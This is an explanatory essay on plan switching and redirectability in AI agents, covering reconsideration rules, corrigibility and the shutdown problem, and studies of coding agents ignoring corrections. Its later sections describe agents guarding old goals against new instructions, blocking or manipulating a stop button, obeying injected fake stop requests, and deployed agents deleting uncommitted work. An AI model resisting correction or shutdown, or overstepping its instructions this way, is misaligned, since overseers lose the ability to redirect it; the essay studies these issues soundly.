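Removing the old attempt also has a drawback, because correct drafts generally help. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy after seeing an incorrect solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

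## When holding to a plan is rational

An agent that starts over at every sign of trouble loses good work along with bad. Some apparent stubbornness is therefore correct, and distinguishing it from bias requires a precise rule for when to switch plans.

### Counting only what is left

An agent should switch plans when

challenger's value from now on − incumbent's value from now on > cost of switching + cost of thinking about it.

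Suppose an agent has done six hours of a ten-hour plan and has four left. Switching to a new plan that reaches the same result in seven hours would add three hours. If the new plan takes only three hours, it saves one, so the agent should switch if deciding and switching together take less than an hour.

The six hours already worked matter only because they cut the current plan's remaining time from ten hours to four. An agent that commits the sunk-cost fallacy counts them again. It rejects the three-hour plan because switching would "waste" six hours, as if the choice were between four hours and nine. But the six hours are gone either way, so staying takes ten hours in total and switching takes nine. An agent makes the opposite mistake if it ignores the finished work, compares the original ten hours with a seven-hour alternative, and switches, replacing four hours of work with seven.

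The hours already spent can still help predict how long the rest will take. If six hours of work got the agent only 30% of the way, finishing at the same pace will take 14 more, so the seven-hour plan is now much better.

Finished work may also be useful to an alternative plan. If four of the six hours produced something that the seven-hour plan also needs, that plan has only three hours left and the agent should switch. An agent that assumes every alternative must start from scratch is biased towards its current plan. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) represents an agent's run as a network of sub-goals, each stored with its result and the resources already spent on it, to find what the agent can reuse after its user changes the request.

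Autoresearch mostly avoids these problems because it compares two versions of the training file only after both exist and the five-minute run is over. Keeping whichever scores better is then the right rule. The login repair is different because one fix is half built and the other is only an idea.

The time needed to compare plans is a reason to keep the current one only until the agent has made the comparison. Suppose a comparison takes 30 minutes and has a 20% chance of revealing a plan that would save two hours, after subtracting the time needed to switch. The expected saving is 24 minutes, less than the comparison would take, so the agent should carry on without comparing. But if it does compare and finds a plan that would save 20 minutes after switching, it should switch, because it can't recover the half hour either way. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for when to compare plans,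 which it has to apply before it knows what the comparison would reveal.

### Plans that settle questions

The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention offers such a rule. In his view, forming an intention settles a practical question. Someone who intends to go to a meeting stops asking whether to go and starts working out how to get there. They ignore options that would make them miss it, and they make other plans assuming they will be there. They can leave details of the plan open, but they have to resist reconsidering it, because a plan saves no thinking if they constantly review it.

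*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for artificial agents. A *compatibility filter* removes any option that conflicts with the agent's existing plans. A *filter override* checks for signs of an important problem or opportunity and can readmit an option that the filter would remove. The agent then deliberates about the remaining options, and may still decide to keep its plan. Unlike a keep-or-discard loop, which scores every challenger, this design leaves most conflicting options unscored.

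Bratman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Rosie, a repair robot that arrives with a new picture tube for a broken display.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that right? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain didn't cover the thinking |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
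| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Ignores it | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Ignores it | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would delay important work | Ignores it | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie is right even though she uses the worse tube. No setting of the override gets every case right, because a more sensitive override leads to more wasted thinking and a less sensitive one to more missed opportunities. An override that fired only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change would make deliberation pointless, since the agent could adopt whatever the override let through.

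Bratman and colleagues left open what should trigger the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), finds the existing answers either too specific to one task or too expensive to compute. Pollack and Ringuette tested an early answer in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their agent reconsidered its target when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v.

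This filter resembles the rule of requiring a margin before switching, except that when an option passes, the agent only reconsiders its plan and does not automatically switch. The filter compares points, which exist only in Tileworld. A general version would compare how desirable each option is overall, but working that out is most of deliberation, so the filter would save almost no work.

Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a new option is much better in at least one respect that it can check with almost no effort. Each respect has its own threshold. A coding agent might compare how many files it would still have to edit for each fix, without working out which fix is better overall. This nearly reverses the rule in Masatlioglu and Ok's model, where being worse on one criterion is enough to exclude an option. However, a fix that is slightly better in five respects and much better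 in none would never prompt the agent to reconsider, even if the small advantages added up to a large one. Cariani hasn't tested the proposal in simulations and says somebody should.

### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, took a simpler approach and had agents reconsider on a timetable. In their version of Tileworld, *cautious* agents reconsidered at every tick of the clock, and *bold* agents never reconsidered until they had finished what they were doing. As Cariani summarises the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. (Cariani would rather call the bold agents stubborn.)

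A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each check costs c minutes, changes that make the plan outdated arrive λ times an hour, and an outdated plan wastes w minutes an hour until the agent notices. If the agent checks every T hours, it notices a change after T/2 hours on average, so the total loss per hour is about

c/T + λwT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2c/(λw)). With six-minute checks, one change every ten hours and 30 minutes wasted per hour, the agent should check every two hours. If changes come four times as often, it should check every hour. The formula assumes that two changes rarely fall between checks.

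Recent experiments on replanning are consistent with this, although they vary how often an agent revises its route to a goal, not whether it looks for a different approach. A robot controller in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) completed an average of 33.7 of 64 pushing tasks when it replanned at every step, and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. In *PilotRL* (2025), a language-model agent in a simulated world succeeded less often and took longer routes when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. Replanning less often does less harm on predictable tasks. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned everything at the start and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned step by step, and used fewer tokens.

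### Which decisions to reopen

An agent can reconsider one step, the plan behind the step, or the goal behind the plan. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes these levels as a stack and proposes a test for stepping back. The agent should step back if planning again from any level, with everything it now knows, would lead it to do something different. Stepping back earlier wastes time on reaching the same conclusion, and stepping back later wastes time on a plan the agent will drop.

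Running this test at every level after every observation would remove path dependence from the agent's planning, because the agent could never end up with a worse plan than it would make from scratch. But it would take a lot of time and computation, so Lucassen and colleagues expect real agents only to approximate it.

They are more worried about an agent reconsidering its highest-level goals. If an agent helps its users only because it has never examined that goal, reconsidering every level of its plans would eventually lead it to examine the goal and abandon it. In small tests on OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the more capable models tended to come closer to meeting the stepping-back test and also had less stable preferences. Those models are now old, and one of the tasks was solving quadratic equations, which is very different from questioning a goal. Still, the argument gives people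 who want a steerable agent a reason to want one that changes its methods easily but is stubborn about its commitment to doing what they ask.

Older agents based on Bratman's theory had explicit conditions for dropping a commitment, such as when the goal had been achieved, had become impossible or no longer mattered. According to the review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a task description in a language-model agent lacks such conditions unless the software records why the commitment is still active and what would justify dropping it. If the login agent recorded that it chose longer sessions because sessions were expiring too soon, it would have grounds to reconsider when it learned that something else was logging users out.

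### Why people are stubborn

People are often flexible about how they reach a goal but refuse to reconsider the goal itself. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) gives the example of someone who drives across town for lasagne sheets when the shop has run out, instead of cooking something else.

Sunk costs can't fully explain this. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs of each either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stick with their choice, even though they had not yet invested anything in it.

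Holton and colleagues suggest three ways in which such stubbornness could be useful:

- It saves thinking, and it lets other people plan around the goal.
- It protects a decision made with a clear head from later temptation, such as a take-out restaurant on the way home.
- It supplies motivation when the real reward is distant or abstract. People play football for exercise and company, but during the game they just try to win.

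Saving thought matters to an AI agent for the same reasons it matters to Rosie. Protection from interference may matter too, because a model's judgement can be worse at some moments than at others. Gemma, for example, often abandoned its hidden answer when an adviser that was right no more often than a coin toss disagreed. A rule against reopening settled questions would have prevented some of those switches, but it would also have blocked good advice. The point about motivation doesn't obviously apply to a program that carries out its next step whether or not the step is rewarding.

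People pursuing a goal also respond more to bad news about it than to equally good news about an alternative. Holton and colleagues propose that people compare the current goal with a stored threshold, much as an animal leaves a feeding patch when the yield drops below the local average. If the current goal is worth 8 and the threshold is 6, an alternative worth 12 changes nothing, but a fall to 5 makes the person look for alternatives. This takes little effort because the person tracks only one option, but it means they miss opportunities. Pointing out what is wrong with someone's current plan may therefore do more to change their mind than praising another one. A plan-then-execute agent behaves similarly, since it looks for alternatives only after its plan fails.

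If stubbornness serves these purposes, it should be strongest when there are many alternatives, information is hard to get, or temptation is likely. It is still unclear whether people adjust their stubbornness to their circumstances.

### How far ahead to commit

Huang and colleagues measured how commitment to a plan affects efficiency when agents search for a coin in an unfamiliar building. Some agents planned only from what they had observed, while others guessed the rest of the route. Some of the guessing agents also received accurate statistics about the layout, for instance that room 3 was west of room 8 in 83% of buildings. All the agents solved nearly every problem, so they differed in how efficiently they did it. The averages below cover three models and 100 problems.

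| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from observations only | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Guesses the layout | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Guesses with the help of statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without statistics, committing to a full route saved about 0.6 calls but caused 2.8 more failures, so it was worthwhile only if a failure counted as less than about a fifth of a call. With statistics, it was worthwhile if a failure counted as less than about 1.2 calls. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend committing far ahead when background knowledge is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, as on a familiar website, and planning cautiously when mistakes are serious, as in a laboratory. A hybrid agent that began by guessing and became cautious after several failures had fewer failures than the guessing agent, with about the same number of calls.

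The statistics were accurate by design, which favours commitment. The models also relied on them too heavily. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote its map in a formal planning language, it sometimes put back a likely connection after observing that it did not exist. Such an agent could keep a bad plan even when its context contained evidence against the plan.

### Committing too soon

An agent can also settle on an interpretation before it has looked at enough evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran a ReAct-style agent ten times on each of 100 questions and recorded its *hidden state*, the network's internal values, at the fourth step of each run. With Llama 3.1 70B, questions whose hidden states were more similar across runs tended to have less variation in the number of steps the agent took (a correlation of −0.35). The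 same pattern appeared in two other models and on another set of questions.

Similar hidden states don't show that the agent committed too soon, or even that it ignored anything. Runs that had retrieved similar text also had similar states, and the similarity of the full text predicted the variation better than the similarity of the states did (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. The relationship between state similarity and variation was also absent on the harder half of the questions. State similarity averaged 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance.

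The measure could also miss the kind of commitment that matters most for path dependence. If an agent chose a different plan in each run and always kept to it, its states might differ widely between runs, and it would look uncommitted. The eight runs in Cai and colleagues' experiment, most of which stayed close to one type of solution, might have looked like that. Detecting premature commitment requires giving an agent evidence that should change its plan and checking whether it does, which Mehta and Datta did not do.

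In one test, telling the agent to commit to a strategy reduced variation by 28% compared with adding neutral text of the same length. The reduction compared with the ordinary agent was smaller and not statistically reliable. Accuracy did not improve.

### Plans as predictions

Wentworth, who modelled incomplete preferences as a committee, suggests a way to be less committed to a plan. In Wentworth's view, when a problem is poorly understood, it is best to treat a plan as a prediction of how things will probably go rather than as a goal, and to aim at a *robust bottleneck*, an obstacle that stands in the way of many different plans.

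Aiming at each step of a plan is safe when the steps are well known, as they are for becoming a doctor. In 1940, nobody knew which approach would produce a solid-state amplifier, so someone trying to build one could not safely plan this way. Wentworth would have started with fast prototyping and better ways to measure what was happening inside the materials, which would have helped with almost any approach. Wentworth later changed the target of his own plan for AI alignment research, but most of the work stayed useful because it addressed a problem that both versions shared.

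The switching rule shows why this helps. Work that only the current plan can use reduces the effort needed to finish that plan and makes every alternative relatively less attractive, whereas work that both plans can use reduces the effort equally and leaves the choice as open as before. In the login repair, a test that reproduces the early logout is useful whichever fix the agent chooses, but editing the four files mostly helps the longer session. Writing the test first therefore makes it easier for the agent to switch plans later, or for a developer to redirect it.

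Treating a plan only as a prediction causes problems when other people depend on it. A colleague who is writing documentation for the longer session needs the agent to finish it or give warning, and a forecast that the agent will probably finish is less useful. Tewari includes such disruption in the penalty for changing a plan, and traces that penalty to Bratman's idea of intentions as commitments. The agent can still work on the bottleneck first and wait to promise a particular fix until it knows more.

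## What a new instruction does to the loop

Premise 3 was that a path-dependent agent is hard to redirect. One way to test this is to work out how a loop responds to each kind of redirection.

Suppose an agent is arranging to ship a company's display stands to a trade fair. The user wants them there quickly, so the agent scores each plan out of ten for speed. Its current plan is air freight, which scored 9. Rail would score 4.

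When a user suggests another plan for the same goal, the agent compares it with its current plan, and path dependence can even make the suggestion more effective. An agent that started with sea freight, which scores 2, and only ever proposed other ships would accept rail as soon as the user mentioned it. An agent with air freight would refuse rail because it is slower, but so would an agent that had compared every plan at once. The user may know something the agent doesn't, such as that airport staff are about to strike. Telling the agent lowers air freight's score, and the agent can then switch if rail scores higher. If the user simply prefers rail, speed is no longer the only criterion, and the user has in effect set a new goal.

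### Four agents and a new goal

Now the company runs short of money, and the user tells the agent to make the shipment as cheap as possible. Air freight scores 3 for low cost, and rail scores 7. The agent should switch to rail unless cancelling the flight would offset rail's four-point advantage. Four agents with the same current plan could respond differently.

| Agent | What it compares | What it does | What would change its mind |
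|---|---|---|---|
| Stale-score | Rail's 7 for cost with air freight's 9 for speed | Keeps air freight | Scoring air freight again |
| Rescoring | Rail's 7 for cost with air freight's 3 for cost | Switches to rail | (Already switched) |
| Variant-only | Cheaper flights with the current flight | Keeps flying | Hearing about rail |
| Goal-guarding | Speed if it accepts the instruction (4) with speed if it refuses (9) | Refuses | A different way of treating instructions |

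The stale-score agent's 9 was accurate, unlike the lucky scores that noise produces, but it measured how well the plan met the old instruction. The basic keep-or-discard program would avoid this mistake because it scores both plans at every comparison, but a version that stores the incumbent's score to save time would make it. The mistake can also make an agent switch too easily. If the new scores ran from 0 to 100, air freight would score 30, but a worse plan scoring 20 would still beat the stored 9.

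The rescoring agent switches at once, so it is a counterexample to premise 3. It may have chosen air freight only because of where its search began, and it may get stuck on another local optimum later, but neither of these slows its response to the user.

The variant-only agent moves to a cheaper airline, which scores 4, and then to a night flight, which scores 5. The user sees the cost falling and may think the agent has followed the instruction. Local proposals can trap an agent even when the goal stays the same, but a new goal makes this more likely because the best plan for it may look nothing like the old plan.

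The goal-guarding agent has up-to-date scores and has considered rail. It refuses because it uses its old goal to score the act of accepting the new one. It would reject the new goal even if it had no current plan and chose from a full list of options, including accepting, refusing and pretending to accept, because accepting leads to a slower delivery. A fairer rule for comparing plans wouldn't help either, since accepting loses by five points. The old goal is a kind of incumbent, because it came first and the agent judges options by it, but it would have the same effect in an agent with no path dependence.

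### Why an agent might protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes the classic argument that almost all advanced systems will protect their *utility functions* from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency. A utility function represents a system's goals by assigning a value to each outcome, much as a scorer does to each plan. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

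*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the argument more general. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, U*. It still uses U to judge a switch to U*, and by U the switch is usually bad. Understanding what the programmers intended therefore doesn't make the agent accept the correction, and may even help it deceive them.

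A goal-guarding agent sometimes has reason to accept a new instruction. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips, until a more powerful AI orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The first AI still chooses whatever leads to more paperclips, but under an ultimatum that may mean changing its goal. Similarly, if the user would otherwise cancel the whole shipment, the goal-guarding agent should accept the instruction, because slow stands serve its goal better than no stands.

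One objection to the argument is that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler point out in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it still has. Once the shipping agent has stopped caring about speed, a slow delivery doesn't conflict with its goals. But the agent has to decide whether to accept the instruction while it still cares about speed, and if rationality merely permits it to accept, it may still refuse.

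Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for people's requests. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it when told to. In the shipping example, accepting the instruction loses five points of speed, so an agent that values following the instruction at more than five points will accept. The argument for goal-guarding therefore depends on what else the agent values, and how much. Thorstad's objection depends on this too, because an agent that values following instructions at six points would still refuse one that lost it eight.

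### Building an agent that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with correction. A corrigible agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible.

Soares and colleagues reject penalising deception as a way to get such an agent, because the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers and so would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

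They also doubt that making an agent uncertain about its goal is enough. For example, an agent that wants to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

The uncertainty can be more useful if the agent's goal is to do whatever the person it serves wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which is based on this idea, an agent learns its goal by interacting with a person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such an agent takes an attempt to turn it off as evidence that being off is better. The shipping agent would likewise take the request for low cost as evidence that it had been scoring plans by the wrong standard. But it may ignore the request if it thinks the user often makes mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that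 a CIRL agent can also disobey a shutdown command when its model of what people value is wrong.

### An order to stop

For the loop to weigh an order to stop against the incumbent, stopping needs a score, and giving it one creates a new problem. Say that finishing the job is worth 9 points, stopping is worth c, and there is an even chance that the user will press a stop button. For one point, the agent can either block the button or trick the user into pressing it. If it does neither, it can expect

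(9 + c) / 2

points on average. Blocking the button gives it 8 and causing a press gives it c − 1. So it blocks the button if c is below 7 and causes a press if c is above 11. The cheaper it is to interfere, the closer c must be to 9. Soares and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

The right value of c also changes as the work goes on. Suppose c is 9, but a delay reduces the value of finishing to 4. Leaving the button alone is now worth 6.5 and causing a press is worth 8, so the agent tries to get the user to stop it.

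A technique called *utility indifference* continually adjusts the value an agent places on stopping to match the value it expects if nobody presses the stop button. The agent then has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a broader use, in which a switch changes the agent from one goal to another and the agent wants neither to block the switch nor to trigger it. The request for low cost could work as such a switch.

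But Soares and colleagues show that, until somebody presses the button, their version of this agent acts as if nobody ever will. It therefore makes no effort to keep the button working. If it wrote software for construction machinery, it wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines respond to a stop command. It can also act to raise the score it expects without improving its real chances. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm.

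In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent would prefer one run to another only if both lasted the same length of time before shutdown. Between a short run and a long one it would have a preferential gap, meaning that it would prefer neither, and making the long run better wouldn't change that.

Suppose the shipping agent can send one crate if it stops tonight and three if it continues until tomorrow. It can make an early stop much less likely, but doing so means it sends one crate fewer whether or not it stops early.

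| | If it stops tonight | If it stops tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the stop | 1 crate (90% likely) | 3 crates (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resists | 0 crates (10% likely) | 2 crates (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of crates resists being stopped. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column and allows the stop because that is better in both. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to choose almost evenly between short and long runs, while performing well for the length they chose.

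Thorstad mainly objects that this imposes a "safety tax", because a longer run is often worth having. In one of the games, an agent can press a button to get three extra moves, enough to reach a second coin. Ordinary agents often learn to press it, but Thornley's agents press it only about half the time. The loss grows without limit as more coins are placed within reach of the longer run.

The same indifference to shutdown can make an agent reckless. If skipping the customs forms let it send one more crate whether or not it was shut down tonight, it would skip them, even if the authorities would then almost certainly shut it down. Thornley answers that people can stop and retrain such an agent because it won't resist.

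*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a separate worry that an agent with incomplete preferences might still manipulate the button. For example, it could arrange to stop when things were going badly and continue when they were going well, without changing the overall chance of a short run. A reply in the comments is that Thornley's agent already strictly prefers not resisting, so it would never choose to resist. That works in the crate example, where resisting loses a crate in both columns, but it depends on resistance having such a disadvantage.

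Even if the proposal succeeds, it covers only orders to stop. An agent that lets people shut it down may still resist changes to its goal while it is running. A user who wanted cheaper shipping might have to stop the agent and start another with the new goal.

### When caution is the incumbent

If the agent's current plan is to wait for approval, its bias towards that plan helps people stay in control. Suppose the agent could book the train without asking. This would save time worth one point but lose 30 points if the user had a reason to object, and the agent knows only that the chance of an objection is between 1% and 10%. Booking is therefore worth between 0.7 points more than waiting and 2 points less. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, the agent keeps its current plan unless an alternative is better across the whole range. Neither option is, so an agent that is waiting for approval keeps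 waiting, and one that already plans to book goes ahead.

A designer can strengthen this effect by requiring any action to beat waiting by a margin. The margin may cause some needless delays, but it protects the user when the agent underestimates the chance of an objection. This protection lasts only if waiting becomes the incumbent again after every approved step. Otherwise the booking becomes the incumbent as soon as the agent starts on it, and the bias favors the booking over the user's next correction.

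Waiting can be risky. An agent that stops halfway may leave the stands in a foreign warehouse, and Soares and colleagues note that abandoning the controls of heavy machinery could endanger people nearby. A strong preference for waiting can also make an agent slow to act when the user tells it to go ahead.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would have no reason to resist an order to shut down, but it might manipulate people into giving one, perhaps by threatening harm. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem, and that these AIs could serve as trip wires that reveal dangerous capabilities.

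### What a redirectable loop needs

The keep-or-discard program needs only a few more lines to handle instructions properly:

```
while time_remains():
    instruction = next_verified_instruction()
    if instruction == STOP:
        return halt_safely()
    if instruction:
        score = scorer_for(instruction)
        plans = [incumbent] + rejected_plans + fresh_plans(instruction)
        incumbent = best(plans, score)
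    challenger = propose(incumbent)
    if score(challenger) > score(incumbent):
        incumbent = challenger
return incumbent
```

A new instruction changes the scorer before the agent compares any plans. The agent never weighs the instruction itself against the current plan, so it can't reject the instruction for serving the old goal poorly.

The agent then scores its current plan again, along with plans it rejected earlier. Rail lost when only speed mattered, but if the agent kept a record of that plan, it can now choose rail without having to come up with it again. Rescoring 20 old plans at five minutes each would take 100 minutes, so the agent may have to test only the most promising ones. The comparison should also count the fee for cancelling the flight.

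Some of the new proposals should come from a context that contains the instruction but not the old plan. Otherwise the agent might anchor on the old plan, rescoring everything correctly but still choosing only among flights.

The agent also has to check who sent the instruction, or anyone could redirect it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) hid fake stop requests in the data agents read during their tasks. Without a way to verify requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes. But some agents continued even after confirming that a request was genuine, citing unfinished work.

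These changes are enough for the stale-score and variant-only agents. They help with a goal-guarding agent only if it can't interfere with the code that reads instructions or the people who write them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns from corrections has an incentive to manipulate people into giving corrections that make a high score easier to get. The shipping agent might accept the new goal of low cost and then talk the user out of insuring the stands. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on restraining an agent that would otherwise resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead tries to make accepting updates part of the goal itself, using a method that can start from any goal, even a wrong one.

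## Do deployed agents change course when told to

An agent's design suggests how it should respond to a new instruction, but only observing it in use can show whether it does. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, because many developers publish records of their sessions with them.

An agent that is told to change plans may carry on with the old one for several reasons. Its program may score the new plan against the old one and reject it. The old plan may take up so much of the context that the model keeps following it. The model may favour a choice because it made that choice itself. The instruction may also have dropped out of the context or never reached it. These causes look much the same from outside but need different remedies.

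| Cause | What should remove the failure |
|---|---|
| Keep-or-discard rule | Changing the rule, or scoring both plans for the new goal |
| Old text in the context | Clearing the context but keeping the files |
| Favouring one's own choice | Telling the model that someone else made the choice |
| Lost or unread instruction | Giving the instruction again |

The studies below can show whether agents are hard to redirect, but not whether a keep-or-discard rule makes them so, because none describes an agent whose program scores its old plan against a new one. Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week research run comes closest to testing the rule. In that run, the agent took up new directions when people firmly required them.

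### What 20,574 sessions show

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, in which developers used an agent either in a code editor or from the command line. They counted a *misalignment* only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back because it went against what the developer asked for or evidently wanted. GPT-5.4 identified these episodes in the sessions, and a second pass removed almost half of them as unsupported. Experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% genuine.

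Episodes occurred about once for every eight developer messages in editors and about once for every twenty on the command line. The most common kind, at 38%, was breaking an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them not to. In nine in ten episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

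Tang and colleagues report that 1,504 episodes, 9.33% of the total, had a resolution that appears in the session. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 1,376 (91.49%), the developer took over in 83, and the agent corrected itself in 45 (2.99%). The figure for self-correction is low in large part because the definition of an episode excludes mistakes that the agent catches before the developer complains.

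When a developer pushed back and the outcome is visible, the agent eventually changed course in 1,376 cases and didn't in 83, a rate of about 94%. But nine in ten outcomes are unknown. Developers are more likely to report that something still fails than to confirm that it works, and those who fix the code themselves may not mention it in the conversation. The true rate could therefore be higher or much lower.

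The researchers also had GPT-5.4 identify the cause of each episode. It attributed 36% of episodes to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received, and only 4% to losing earlier context, as when an agent went back to an interface style the developer had already replaced. Lost context therefore looks like a minor cause, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on the cause only 72% of the time and could not determine it for 27% of episodes.

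### How often developers push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing collection of almost 18,000 sessions. An early release supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' data. The paper sorts pushback into three types: corrections, in which the user supplies missing information or changes direction; rejections, in which the user refuses or undoes the work; and failure reports, in which the user says that the work doesn't function. Users of Claude Code pushed back in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4% or 5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

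This is far more pushback than we would expect from Tang and colleagues' rates, partly because a correction can be a user changing their mind and partly because one episode can contain several corrections. The labels are also rough. In test cases, the model's labels for whether a message was pushback matched people's labels 79% of the time.

Users often interrupt an agent when it has finished a plan but not yet carried it out, which is when changing the plan takes the least effort. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave planning mode, although that action makes up only 0.1% of all actions.

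Neither study measures how often an agent obeys a correction at once. This is hard to infer from the developer's next message, which might repeat the complaint, raise a new one or move on. A developer who says nothing more might be satisfied or might have given up. In one SWE-chat session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite several corrections, but it may have been trying to comply all along without knowing which setting was right. The software saves a session only when the user commits code, so SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, and these may well include the worst failures of redirection.

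Researchers also can't simply rerun a recorded session with another agent to see whether it follows the correction. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) give the example of a user who objects that an agent committed a change too early, which makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. They replace the recorded messages with a simulated user, built from what the real user wanted and when. They tested it with one agent that avoided the actions the real user had objected to and another that repeated them. The agent that avoided them did better only 66.3% of the time, so simulated users are still a rough substitute.

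### Old values in the context

Controlled tests are less realistic than deployment, but they show what an agent does after a known change. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tell a model about successive changes to the same thing, leave the whole history in its context and ask for the current value. In one dialogue, a user's preferred way of learning changes from visual material to reading. When asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered "visual".

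In a simpler version of the test, 331 of Qwen's 333 errors were old values of the right variable. The model did almost perfectly on equally long prompts without updates, so length alone didn't cause the errors.

Guo and colleagues then found that the models still represented the new value internally when they answered with an old one. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to identify the current value. When the models answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the figure was between 3% and 7%.

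The errors seem to come from *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. When Qwen failed, it gave more attention to old values. When the researchers shifted attention towards the current value in Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 395 of 467 such errors without making any correct answers wrong.

They explain the competition with a simplified model in which each value's chance of selection is proportional to

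exp(its attention score / T)

where T is a constant. Suppose this quantity is four times as large for the current value as for any old one. With one old value in the context, the model picks the current one with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. With eight old values, the probability is 4/(4 + 8), or 33%. An agent whose plan has changed eight times could therefore return to an outdated plan most of the time without forgetting the latest one.

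Old text in the context explains these failures better than an agent's attachment to its choice, since the preferences were the user's. A reminder of the current value raised accuracy from 41% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 42% to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. Mentioning the old value could make answers worse, even when it was clearly labeled. When Guo and colleagues moved a remark about a past preference closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. With a weak model, a developer might do better to say "renew the session at every click" than to explain at length why the longer session was wrong.

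Stronger models have much less trouble with plain updates. GPT-4o gave no old answers in the test with the moved remark. It failed on 32 of 36 prompts with 256 old values, but GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. On procurement and scheduling problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. Their other responses were invalid or incomplete, and none was a choice based on the old constraints.

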